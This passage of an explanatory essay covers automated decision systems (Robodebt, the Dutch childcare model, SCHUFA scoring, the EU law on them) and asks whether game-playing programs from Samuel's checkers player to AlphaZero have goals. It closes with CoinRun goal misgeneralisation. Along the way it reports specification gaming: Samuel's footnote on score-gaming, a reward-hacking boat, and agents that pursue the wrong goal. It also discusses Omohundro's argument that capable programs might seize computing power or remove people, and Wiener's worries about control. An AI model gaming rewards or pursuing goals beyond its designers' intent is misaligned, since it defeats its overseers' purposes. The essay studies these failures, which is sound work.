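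Robodebt fits the tool view almost perfectly. People wrote the rule, could foresee its main effect, and set the goal of saving money. The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Nothing in the averaging rule represented that target, and the calculation would have stayed the same if the target had been reached early. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments using automated decisions publish their business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. That remedy suits a written rule very well, because anyone who knew the benefit law and saw the instruction to divide a year's income by 26 could have spotted the problem.

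### Scores learned from past cases

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to pick out childcare-benefit claims for its staff to check. The model learned from past claims that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new claim a risk score. Claims with the highest scores went to an official, who received no explanation for the score.

The learning algorithm set the weights, but people chose what information to give it, including whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. People also decided the consequences of paperwork errors. Officials often demanded a whole year's benefit back over a small error, and some families ended up tens of thousands of euros in debt. The model had no part in setting that policy, but it helped determine which families were affected.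 The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

Past decisions can also distort what such a model learns, even if nobody writes a discriminatory rule. If officials have checked one group more closely than others, they will have found more errors in that group, and the records will make it look riskier than it is. The digital-rights organisation EFF describes the same problem in predictive policing. Police make most of their arrests in the neighbourhoods they already patrol, so a program trained on arrest records sends them back there.

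SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, holds data on about 68 million people and sells banks, shops and phone companies a score for how likely a customer is to pay. The method assumes that people will behave like others with similar records. SCHUFA uses logistic regression, a long-established statistical technique, and heise online's *NextGen Scoring* reports that its chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, ruled out complex AI models because they would be harder to explain. Logistic regression calculates a probability p from a weighted sum z:

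z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each x is a fact about the person and each b is a weight. In an invented example, x₁ is the number of recent loans, x₂ is 1 for anyone who has defaulted before and 0 for everyone else, and the weights are b₀ = −4, b₁ = 0.5 and b₂ = 1.5. Someone with two recent loans and no past default has z = −3, which gives a 4.7 per cent chance of not paying. A past default raises z to −1.5 and the chance to 18 per cent. A computer searches for the weights that make past customers' actual repayment records most probable. People choose the facts to include, the definition of non-payment and the years of data. SCHUFA, for example, built its previous scores for banks and other industries in 2016, using data from 2014. A bank then decides how high a risk it will accept.

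SCHUFA's staff choose the inputs to its score and have also simplified how the score combines them. The company used to have more than 50 scores, in which the effect of one factor could depend on several others. Applying for a credit card, for example, involved six factors, and SCHUFA could tell customers only that the effect on their score depended on the individual case. The new score uses twelve criteria out of a possible 250, according to BIIA, a trade association for the business information industry. SCHUFA adds up the points for each criterion to give a score from 100 to 999. Staff removed most of the interactions between factors and dropped some factors that were useful for prediction but hard to explain, such as the number of credit cards a person has. They gave up the accuracy gained from newer data to make the score simpler. The new score is therefore a rule learned from data and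 then edited by staff.

Even so, many people can't make sense of their scores. A report on the new system by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), describes people whose rating fell from "excellent" to "good", "acceptable" or worse with no change in their finances. One of them called the drop neither transparent nor justified. SCHUFA can fairly reply that anyone can now check the addition, but the addition doesn't explain why a criterion is worth a certain number of points. That depends partly on how millions of other people repaid their debts and partly on choices the staff made about the model. Publishing the rule would have exposed Robodebt, but it explains less here.

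### When a score counts as a decision

SCHUFA long maintained that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. A woman identified in court papers as OQ challenged this after a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had worked out her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general description of the method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets.

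The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law allows exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, if legislation authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented.

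In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a credit score can itself be a decision of this kind. A German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases when the applicant has a poor score. The CJEU held that if the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit, the credit agency makes an automated decision by producing it. Otherwise, it reasoned, nobody would have to explain the refusal, because the bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, and the agency could say that it had decided nothing. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22.

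Under the ruling, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how people use it. The score is a decision if a bank turns away nearly everyone below 500 points, but it may be only information if a loan officer treats it as one consideration among many. It is hard to say how much weight a bank can give a score before it becomes a decision, and according to vzbv nobody has settled this in general terms. Birkholz said that "a few" of SCHUFA's customers had changed their procedures after the judgment.

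Article 22 applies to both written and learned rules. If Robodebt had operated in the EU, the article would have covered every debt notice sent without an official's involvement, since a demand for repayment has legal effects. The Dutch model is a less clear case, because its score determined whom officials checked, and an official then handled the claim. A court might still apply the SCHUFA reasoning if officials nearly always demanded money from people with high scores, although being checked is not the same as losing a benefit.

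### The boundary in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and, for "explicit or implicit objectives", infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Because the objectives can be implicit, the Act can cover a system whose objective nobody wrote down. Floridi's definition would exclude such a system.

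Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Robodebt is not AI on that test, because people defined the whole procedure and the computer carried it out. The Dutch model is AI because it learned its rule from past claims. The Act lists assessing eligibility for public benefits among its high-risk uses.

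It is unclear whether the Act covers SCHUFA's score. The score's weights come from data, and the Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, which suggests that lawmakers had companies like SCHUFA in mind. But the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude some systems that infer only in a narrow way. They mention linear and logistic regression in a passage on established optimisation methods that don't go beyond "basic data processing". SCHUFA's score falls outside the Act if that passage covers any use of logistic regression, but is probably inside if it covers only the use of regression to speed up other calculations. The second reading seems better, since the first would let a lender avoid the rules on credit scoring by using one of the most common methods of credit scoring. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and the CJEU has the final say.

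The legal definition of AI doesn't quite match the difference between written and learned rules either. A system can count as AI even if no part of it was learned from data, because the Act also covers systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded. The guidelines give the example of early expert systems for medical diagnosis, in which doctors supplied the knowledge and the program drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules and rewording Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, but it didn't propose changing the definition of an AI system.

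Under these rules, Robodebt counts as an automated decision but not as AI, while SCHUFA's score is sometimes a decision and probably AI. We can't tell from either category how much harm a system can do, since Robodebt caused harm with very simple software.

### Is most AI like this?

Someone could accept that chess programs and chatbots are different and still argue that most AI consists of systems like those used for benefit and credit decisions. The claim is plausible if "AI" means whatever people sell under that name. EFF's essay, for instance, uses the term because vendors and government agencies commonly use it for "automated algorithmic decision making". Figures that would confirm the claim are much harder to find.

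Many such systems exist. For *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages for systems that use machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They found about 50 real uses, including predictions of crime, school dropout and creditworthiness, and examined eight closely. All eight had similar weaknesses. For example, a model may predict something easy to measure, such as arrests, instead of what the decision-maker cares about, such as crime. The study didn't sample all AI, so it can't be used to estimate what share of AI these systems make up.

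Official inventories come closer. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 1,110 AI uses in the 2024 inventories of eleven federal agencies. Of these, 282 were generative, meaning that they produced text, images or other content. The other three-quarters or so included a lot of classification and prediction, but generative uses had risen from 32 the year before, so the proportions were changing fast. The government also instructed agencies to leave out of the 2024 inventory systems whose behaviour is "defined only by human-defined rules". This would exclude a system like Robodebt, so the inventory can't show whether most automated decisions follow written rules.

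Business surveys usually count companies instead of systems. In McKinsey's 2025 global survey, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisation was scaling up AI agents somewhere in the business, and another 39 per cent said theirs was experimenting with them. A bank with one experimental agent and forty fraud models would count once towards those figures. Eurostat found that about a fifth of EU firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, most often to analyse written language. That category could include both a simple complaint-sorting program and a large language model.

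The answer also depends on whether one counts systems or outputs. An organisation might run nine chatbots, each handling a thousand conversations a day, and one fraud detector that scores ten million payments a day. Nine-tenths of its systems would be generative, but the fraud detector would produce more than 99.9 per cent of the outputs if each conversation counts as one. The available data are not enough to determine whether most AI is automated decision-making, and they don't support the stronger claim that most of it follows rules people wrote. Even if we knew that most AI was automated decision-making, we still wouldn't know whether a particular system outside that majority has goals.

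### Responsibility and human goals

Mueller worries that treating machines as agents lets the people behind them escape blame. EFF makes a similar complaint, and adds that AI does what we teach it to. In its example, a model has learned that countries under missile attack nearly always retaliate, so it recommends retaliation after mistaking a flock of birds for missiles. The example partly undermines EFF's claim about teaching, since nobody taught the model to mistake birds for missiles. EFF's point about blame is stronger, because people would still have chosen to connect the model to the weapons.

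In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the philosopher Elena Popa defends a version of this view on which machines can still be agents. She adopts a minimal definition of agency, on which an agent is distinct from its surroundings and does something by itself according to a goal or norm. It doesn't have to represent the goal. A flexible enough AI system can meet this definition, but in Popa's view its goal belongs to the people who designed and approved it, whereas an animal's goals, such as survival, come from its biology. A machine may set itself sub-goals, but only to serve the purpose people built it for.

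She disputes the "responsibility gap", an idea from the philosopher Andreas Matthias. He argued in 2004 that when a machine learns from its surroundings, its makers can no longer predict or control everything it does, so it may be unfair to hold them responsible. Popa replies that the gap appears only if we look at the machine's operations and ignore what people wanted from it. She asks what the machine was supposed to achieve and what other norms it should have respected. One of her examples is a robot toy that learns to race around a flat and injures a child. The toy was meant to entertain, and it may well have done so, but its designers should also have made sure it was safe. We can judge this without understanding the rule the robot learned, which helps when that rule is opaque.

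Popa's questions are useful for analysing Robodebt, although it was too rigid to be an agent even by her minimal definition. Its purpose was to recover overpayments, and it violated the law that tied benefits to actual fortnightly income. But the Cabinet proposal concealed the averaging, so the official statement of Robodebt's purpose and method would have misled anyone who relied on it. Popa recognises that people may pursue undeclared goals and wants regulators to look for discrepancies. In Robodebt's case, finding the discrepancy took a royal commission with access to thousands of internal documents.

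In the Dutch case, Popa's approach points to the people who gave the model nationality data and those who chose the harsh repayment policy. Critics can fault either choice without reconstructing how the model weighed each fact. It would be harder to assign blame for a pattern the model found by itself in data that looked harmless. Popa agrees with Matthias that people should not be blamed for what they could not fully control, and her usual remedy is better design and testing. That gives designers a duty to fix the problem but doesn't show that anyone was to blame the first time, so part of Matthias's responsibility gap remains.

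The SCHUFA case also had a gap, but it arose because two companies divided the work. The agency wanted accurate predictions and the bank wanted to avoid losses, and each could refer a rejected customer to the other. Human goals lay behind the score, but that doesn't settle which company owed OQ an explanation. Popa allows responsibility to be shared but doesn't explain how to divide it, which the CJEU had to do.

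But these systems can't be used to test her claim that a machine's own goals are only ever sub-goals of human ones, because none of them forms any goals.

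## Game-playing programs, from Samuel's checkers player to AlphaZero

Programs that play checkers or chess are a better test of Popa's claim. They choose each move by where it leads, and they pursue intermediate aims, such as gaining a piece, in order to win. Some also learned to judge positions by playing, so we can ask how much of their behaviour came from the people who built them. Two scientists disagreed about this in 1960, and the program they disagreed about was simple enough that we can check both of their claims against it.

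### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, worked for some years in his spare time on a program that learned to play checkers. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes the program in detail. It could not play perfectly by brute force. Samuel estimated that following every path through the game would take 10²¹ centuries, even at three moves per billionth of a second.

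Samuel's program looked a few moves ahead, scored each resulting position, and worked backwards on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. Programmers call this procedure minimax. Suppose the program has two possible moves. After the first, the opponent's replies lead to scores of +7 or −3, and after the second they lead to +2 or +1. The opponent would choose −3 after the first move and +1 after the second, so the program plays the second. Samuel's version normally looked at least three moves ahead, and up to 20 if there were captures to follow.

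The score was a weighted sum:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f compares the two sides on one feature of the board, such as how many squares they can move to or how well they control the centre. Samuel wrote 38 of these features. The program used 16 at a time, kept the other 22 in reserve, and replaced any feature that was repeatedly the least useful. It also set the weights, including whether each was positive or negative. The only term Samuel did not let it change was the piece advantage.

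The learning relied on the fact that a score is more trustworthy if it comes from looking further ahead. After each move, the program compared the score it had saved for its previous position with the score it now got by looking ahead. Call the change delta. For each feature the program kept a number C, between −1 and 1, recording how consistently the feature's contribution had the same sign as delta. The update was a running average:

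C ← C + (s − C)/N

Here s is 1 if the signs matched this time and −1 if they didn't. N started at 16 and rose in steps to 256, so later moves changed C less.

Suppose mobility counted against the program in the saved score, and the position then turned out to be worse than that score. Mobility's contribution and delta are both negative, so C for mobility rises. If C was 0.20 and N is 16, it becomes 0.20 + 0.80/16 = 0.25. The program then sets the weights by comparing each C with the largest one. If the largest is between n and n + 1 times as big, its weight becomes 2ⁿ times as big. If the largest C is 0.48, the ratio falls from 2.4 to 1.92, so this one move doubles mobility's weight from a quarter of the top weight to half.

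The program practiced by playing against itself, with the two sides called Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game and then copied Alpha's if Alpha had done better. If Alpha lost too often, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from a bad formula.

Samuel reported that the program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. That was remarkable for 1959, but Samuel was no checkers master, and the program's reputation soon exceeded its playing strength. In 1962 it won a single game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion. Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who worked on a later checkers program, points out in an account reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* that Nealey didn't win that title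 until 1966. Nealey won the rematch with one win and five draws, and in 1966 the program lost all eight games it played against the two players contesting the world championship.

### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, who had helped write the 1943 torpedo paper, argued that checkers programs of this kind escaped from their maker's "completely effective control". He made the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, a lecture that *Science* published in May 1960. Learning machines, he wrote, could beat their programmer at checkers after 10 to 20 hours of play, and their opponents found them original both in tactics and in how they weighed the features of a position. Wiener was answering the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in, from which people tended to conclude that a machine must always remain under its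 maker's control.

Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but his main argument was that they may do so too late. The machine works much faster than they do, and once it learns, its designer no longer understands many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions. It may do harm before anyone works out what it is doing, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver reacts. An off switch isn't enough, because people also need information about when to use it. Wiener compared the lack of this information to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but he can't stand up because he can't feel the position of his limbs.

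If people can't count on being able to stop a machine in time, they have to get its purpose right before they start it. Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he realized he should stop it. He also expected that armed forces might train learning machines on war games to decide when to launch weapons. If the scoring of the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but destroy the country.

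Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces passages in which he insisted that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out only what someone has put in. He wrote that its apparent intentions "are the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. It can do nothing, he argued, until someone has told it how to proceed. He concluded that anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

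Samuel set the goal of his checkers program himself. He chose the game and fixed the sign of the piece advantage, which made it good to have more pieces than the opponent. In his 1959 paper, he noted that reversing this sign would make the program play give-away checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces, and that learning would then only make it better at giving them away. The learning procedure could not restore the sign or prefer one game to the other.

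The claim that nothing comes out unless someone has put it in is harder to defend. Samuel wrote that the correct signs and weights of the features were unknown when learning began. In the first 28 practice games, at least 20 different features had the top weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with their signs reversed. Samuel had put in the features and the learning procedure, but not those weights. He could reply that the weights were "subsidiary", since the program derived them by his rules. But in that sense people put in everything a program does, including things that would horrify them, so the claim gives no reassurance about what a program will do.

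Samuel ends by arguing that anyone who thinks a machine can have intentions of its own must believe either in magic or that people are as mechanical as machines. This misses Wiener's argument, which doesn't depend on the machine having a will, since a machine can act in ways its maker doesn't understand without wanting anything.

Wiener's claim about control fits the checkers program only loosely. The program took about 30 seconds per move and regularly printed its leading features, and Samuel could return it to an earlier state by hand. When the first series of games showed that its learning was erratic, he identified several causes, such as opponents' bad moves often misleading the program, and changed the procedure. He understood the problem too late to save those games, but the only loss was machine time. Samuel could no longer beat the program or foresee its moves, which may mean his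 control was less than "completely effective", but he could still stop the program and correct it.

Wiener's warning about purposes has better support, from one of Samuel's footnotes. The learning procedure rewarded the program when its score for the current position matched its score after looking ahead. Samuel saw that a program could achieve this by basing its score on something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, without learning anything about checkers. He prevented this by forcing the program to include the piece advantage. Russell and Norvig's example of a vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt shows the same kind of gap between measure and purpose. Samuel could close the gap because he had written every feature himself and knew what each one measured.

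The exchange didn't change Samuel's mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Almost two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, which comments on a 1952 paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) judged Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified". He also quoted a passage from the 1952 paper that closely resembled his own reply. In that passage, Wiener wrote that machines were dangerous because they embodied human stupidity, not because they had any independent will. Samuel attributed Wiener's earlier calm partly to a belief that computers would always be severely limited.

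### Lovelace, Turing and Moor

Samuel was restating what the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She said the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Halpern, in *No Ghost in the Machine*, regards her remark as definitive. On his reading, a computer can do only what we know how to instruct it to do, but it can do all of that, which is why computers keep producing feats that look like thought.

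Alan Turing answered Lovelace in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He wrote that machines often surprised him because he hadn't worked out everything that followed from what he had told them to do. He thought people wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He also proposed building a machine that would learn as a child does, and expected that its teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside it.

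Halpern dislikes the argument from surprise. He points out that an audience is surprised when a magician makes an elephant vanish, but would be even more surprised if the elephant were still there. He is right that surprise proves little by itself, since it depends on what the observer expected. A learning machine is a stronger answer to Lovelace, and Samuel built a modest one within the decade. Her remark is true of its learning procedure, because Samuel knew how to order a computer to adjust weights, but false of the rule that resulted, because he didn't know what the final weights should be and so couldn't have ordered the computer to use them.

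In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the philosopher James Moor uses the same program to argue that computers make decisions in an ordinary sense. He distinguishes two senses of "making a decision". The narrow sense is just arriving at a course of action, as when someone picks a card. The broad sense includes finding out what the options are, weighing them and choosing on that basis. A coin toss can settle a decision only in the narrow sense. Samuel's program found its legal moves, examined where they led, compared the results and chose one, which Moor calls "a paradigm of decision making". Robodebt's averaging rule made decisions only in the narrow sense, since it never compared one option with another.

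Moor considers the objection that decisions must be conscious. He replies that people make many decisions without being aware of them, for example when driving in heavy traffic with their minds on something else. To the objection that people merely use computers to decide, he replies that the power to make a decision is different from the ability. Voters use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. (He also believed that the program had beaten a checkers champion, but nothing in the argument depends on that.)

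Moor's conclusion is modest, because a program can weigh options without caring about the result. Still, it makes Samuel's program an agent with a goal in a thin sense, since the program selects its moves to win. Moor thought the point mattered in practice, because delegating decisions means delegating control, and people who deny that computers decide may not notice how much control they have given up. Milton Mueller has the opposite worry, that people will blame the machine and forget who built it. Both can be right, since a bank that leaves lending decisions to a program has given up some control and is still responsible for having done so.

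### Deep Blue and AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same general method as Samuel's program but relied much less on learning. It could examine about 200 million positions a second and scored them on roughly 8,000 features. Its engineers, with help from grandmasters, chose the features and set most of the weights by hand. People therefore wrote almost all of its rule for choosing moves, yet none of them could have beaten Kasparov or predicted the program's moves without running it.

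Halpern argues that Deep Blue didn't really play chess, because the game tests human concentration, memory and stamina, and the computer used speed instead. This fairly describes how Deep Blue won, but it doesn't rule out that the program was pursuing a win. Kasparov could still best predict its moves by taking Dennett's intentional stance.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, returned to learning and used no human-designed features. Its designers gave it the rules of chess and a reward that depended only on whether it won, drew or lost. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes Leela Chess Zero, an engine trained in the same way. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a prediction of the result. A search program then explores possible continuations. It spends more visits on moves that have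 a higher probability or a better predicted result, and plays the move with the most visits.

The system plays both sides of a game this way, then trains on the game. If the network gave a move a probability of 10 per cent but 60 of the search's 100 visits went to that move, training pushes the probability towards 60 per cent. If the network predicted 0.2 for one side, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and that side won, the error is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and training changes the weights to reduce it. As in Samuel's program, a quick judgement moves towards the result of a slower look-ahead, but the network learns what to notice on the board without being told.

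The chess version of DeepMind's AlphaZero trained for nine hours on about 44 million games against itself, using thousands of specialised processors. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then a leading conventional engine, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined around 60,000 positions a second, a thousandth as many as Stockfish, so it relied much more on its judgement of each position. People had supplied the rules, the structure of the network, the search procedure and the reward, but training produced everything AlphaZero used to tell a good position from a bad one. Its goal still came from people, through the reward. If they had reversed the reward, AlphaZero would have learned to lose, as Samuel's program would have.

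### Look-ahead that nobody wrote

AlphaZero looks ahead because its programmers wrote a search procedure that does so. But Leela's network plays well even without search. If it processes each position once and plays the move to which it gives the highest probability, it reaches a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It could do this by recognising patterns, such as a knight that attacks two pieces at once, or it could have learned to work out future moves internally.

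In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used puzzles with a single winning move to test whether Leela's network looks ahead. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should already represent the rook's move internally when it chooses the knight's.

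The network has a separate set of activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues trained a probe, a small model that predicts a particular fact from the activations, to identify the player's own next move after the opponent's reply. It was right 92 per cent of the time. However, a probe can show only that the information is present, not that the network uses it.

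To test this, they made a slightly altered copy of each position, for example by removing a piece. They selected changes that strongly affected the network's choice of move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original position and, in one layer, replaced the activations for a single square with those from the altered copy. If this made the network much less likely to choose the right move, the original activations must have held information it needed.

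They measured the effect in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct move. Replacing the tenth-layer activations for the square where the later move would land (h4 in the example) lowered the log-odds by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from any square other than the changed one and the two on which the player's moves land. This averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to about 37 per cent.

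They also found a part of the network that often carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. The network was using information about the later move to choose the earlier one, though nobody had programmed it to do so.

Jenner and colleagues' selection of positions favoured those where the network would look ahead, and they don't claim that it does so in every position. Many of their puzzles involve sacrifices that the opponent immediately captures, and the results are weaker for puzzles that don't. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play,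 but that this varies greatly between positions.

Even when look-ahead works, it doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann and colleagues read off the move the network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, an intermediate layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. They repeated the tests for look-ahead on 8,648 of these puzzles and found it working much as usual, but later layers increasingly favoured safe moves over aggressive ones. When they altered the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

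Popa claims that a machine's own goals are only sub-goals of human ones. Gaining a piece or controlling the centre fits her description, since each serves the goal of winning that people gave the program. A preference for safe play usually does too. In these puzzles, however, it overrides a winning move that the network has already found, and Sandmann and colleagues show that the network's own training target would put almost all of its weight on that move. No person chose this preference, and here it works against winning. It may be only a habit that suits most positions, so this isn't enough to call it a rival goal, but it isn't a sub-goal of winning in these positions either.

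The tests also partly answer whether the goal is represented inside the system. The network represents future moves and predicts who will win, and both can affect what the full engine plays. In that respect it resembles a car's navigation system, except that the network acquired its method for finding moves through training. The experiments provide no evidence that the network wants to win.

### Whether the goal belongs to the program or to us

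The logician Jan Broersen denies that a chess program has goals. In a 2018 Responsible Intelligent Systems blog post, *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, he replies to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who had argued that a sufficiently capable chess program might try to acquire more computing power, or remove people who stood in its way, because that would help it win. Broersen writes that people define both the space of possible moves and the algorithm that searches it, so the program "has no goals: we have". He thinks it makes no difference whether the program uses written rules or a neural network.

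His argument doesn't show that the goal is only ours, though he is probably right if he means that no chess program has goals in the way people do. In each of AlphaZero's 44 million training games, one side was steering towards a win for White and the other towards a win for Black. DeepMind's engineers wanted a strong program and had no reason to care which side won a particular game, so they held neither of the goals they had set. The same was true of Samuel when Alpha played Beta.

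The technique also makes more difference than Broersen allows. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead inside Leela's network that no person had written. People wrote the procedure that trained the network, so reading their work wouldn't explain how the network chooses a move.

Broersen's main argument is better, and it works even if we grant that the program has a goal in some thin sense. He says a chess program's goal has meaning only within the space of chess moves. AlphaZero can output only legal moves, so buying more processors is not an option it could choose or reject, and more computing power would only help it search the same game more deeply. This seems a decisive reply to the idea that such a program could become dangerous just by getting better at chess.

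A system can do harm even if it stays within the space people have defined. Wiener's bottle factory only makes bottles, and it still ruins its owner. Broersen also accepts that the argument stops working if people widen the space. He writes that if someone teaches chess to a military drone that can already identify and kill people, we shouldn't be surprised when it kills its opponent. We are protected from AlphaZero because it can do very few things, and we would lose that protection if the same training method produced a program that could also send messages or run other software.

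## CoinRun: a trained agent that learned the wrong goal

AlphaZero plays the same game in matches as in training, so whatever earned reward in training also wins matches. Most trained systems have to work in conditions that differ from their training, where it matters exactly what they learned to pursue. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to collect the coin and then moved it. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they usually ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level.

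### How reward adjusts a policy

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's weights so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. In CoinRun, the agent gets a reward only when it reaches the coin at the end. Jumping over a pit halfway through earns nothing at the time, even though the agent can't reach the coin without it.

Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, which deals with this delay by training two things at once. The actor is the policy, which chooses the moves. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come. In simplified form, the critic's estimate V for a situation s changes after each step as follows:

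V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, α is a step size, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the quantity in brackets is positive, the step went better than the critic predicted, and training makes the actor more likely to repeat it.

Suppose every estimate starts at 0, α is 0.1, γ is 0.999 and the coin gives a reward of 10. When the agent first touches the coin, the estimate for the situation just before rises to 1. The next time the agent takes that route, the estimate for the situation one step earlier rises to about 0.1, although that step earned no reward. Over many attempts, the credit spreads backwards until a situation 100 steps before the coin has a value of about 9.05, so falling into a pit there registers as a large loss.

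In practice, a neural network computes the estimates and the moves from the picture on the screen, so adjusting the network after one scene also changes what the agent does in similar scenes. This lets the agent handle levels it has never seen, but what it does there depends on which features of the training levels the network learned.

### Moving the coin

The agent starts at the left of each level. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Touching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the attempt, and nothing else gave a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. The game comes from a collection whose designers varied the levels so that agents would have to learn general skills instead of memorising a route.

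For the test, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach, and counted how often it got to the end without hitting the coin. An agent that couldn't see the coin would sometimes hit it by accident, so they also estimated how often such an agent would miss it. The trained agents missed it less often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely, but they generally ran past it.

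Langosco and colleagues then trained new agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a separate replication in which an agent trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of each level could find coins anywhere.

A rough calculation suggests why so few levels can matter. One hypothetical agent always collects the coin, and another always runs to the end, hitting a randomly placed coin half the time. If the coin never moves in training, both average 10 points, so the reward favours neither. If the coin is placed randomly in 2 per cent of levels, the runner averages 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 9.9. The difference is only 1 per cent, but it always favours the agent that collects the coin.

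### Two goals that fit the same levels

This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. In new conditions, an agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers intended. This can't happen in the same way to a heat-seeking missile whose designers wrote the rule that steers it towards heat. The missile may chase a flare, but anyone who understands the design can predict that.

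In CoinRun the programmers did write "coin", but they wrote it in the program that hands out the reward, which is not part of the agent. The agent receives a picture and outputs a move. Training had to find a policy that earned reward on the examples, and at least two descriptions of success fitted every one of them:

R = 10 for touching the coin

R′ = 10 for reaching the right-hand end

If the programmers had rewarded R′ instead, training would have gone almost exactly the same way. The resulting policy depended on what was easier for the network to learn, and moving right was apparently easier than recognising a coin and going to it. A missile with a learned seeker has some of the same weakness, since a network that has seen tanks only on roads may have learned to identify them partly by the road.

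Milton Mueller's explanation of the boat that circled for points doesn't apply to CoinRun. The boat scored highly on a badly chosen reward. CoinRun's reward was exactly what the designers wanted, but the agent scored poorly on it once the coin moved. The agent was still skilled, unlike one that forgets how to jump and falls into the first pit. Langosco and colleagues consider misdirected skill potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more while pursuing the wrong goal.

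People chose the training levels, left the goal ambiguous and can correct the mistake, as Mueller could point out, and the 2 per cent result supports him. But they can correct it only after someone notices that the coin is always at the end of the level. CoinRun's designers put it there in every level, even though they were specifically trying to test whether skills carry over to new levels.

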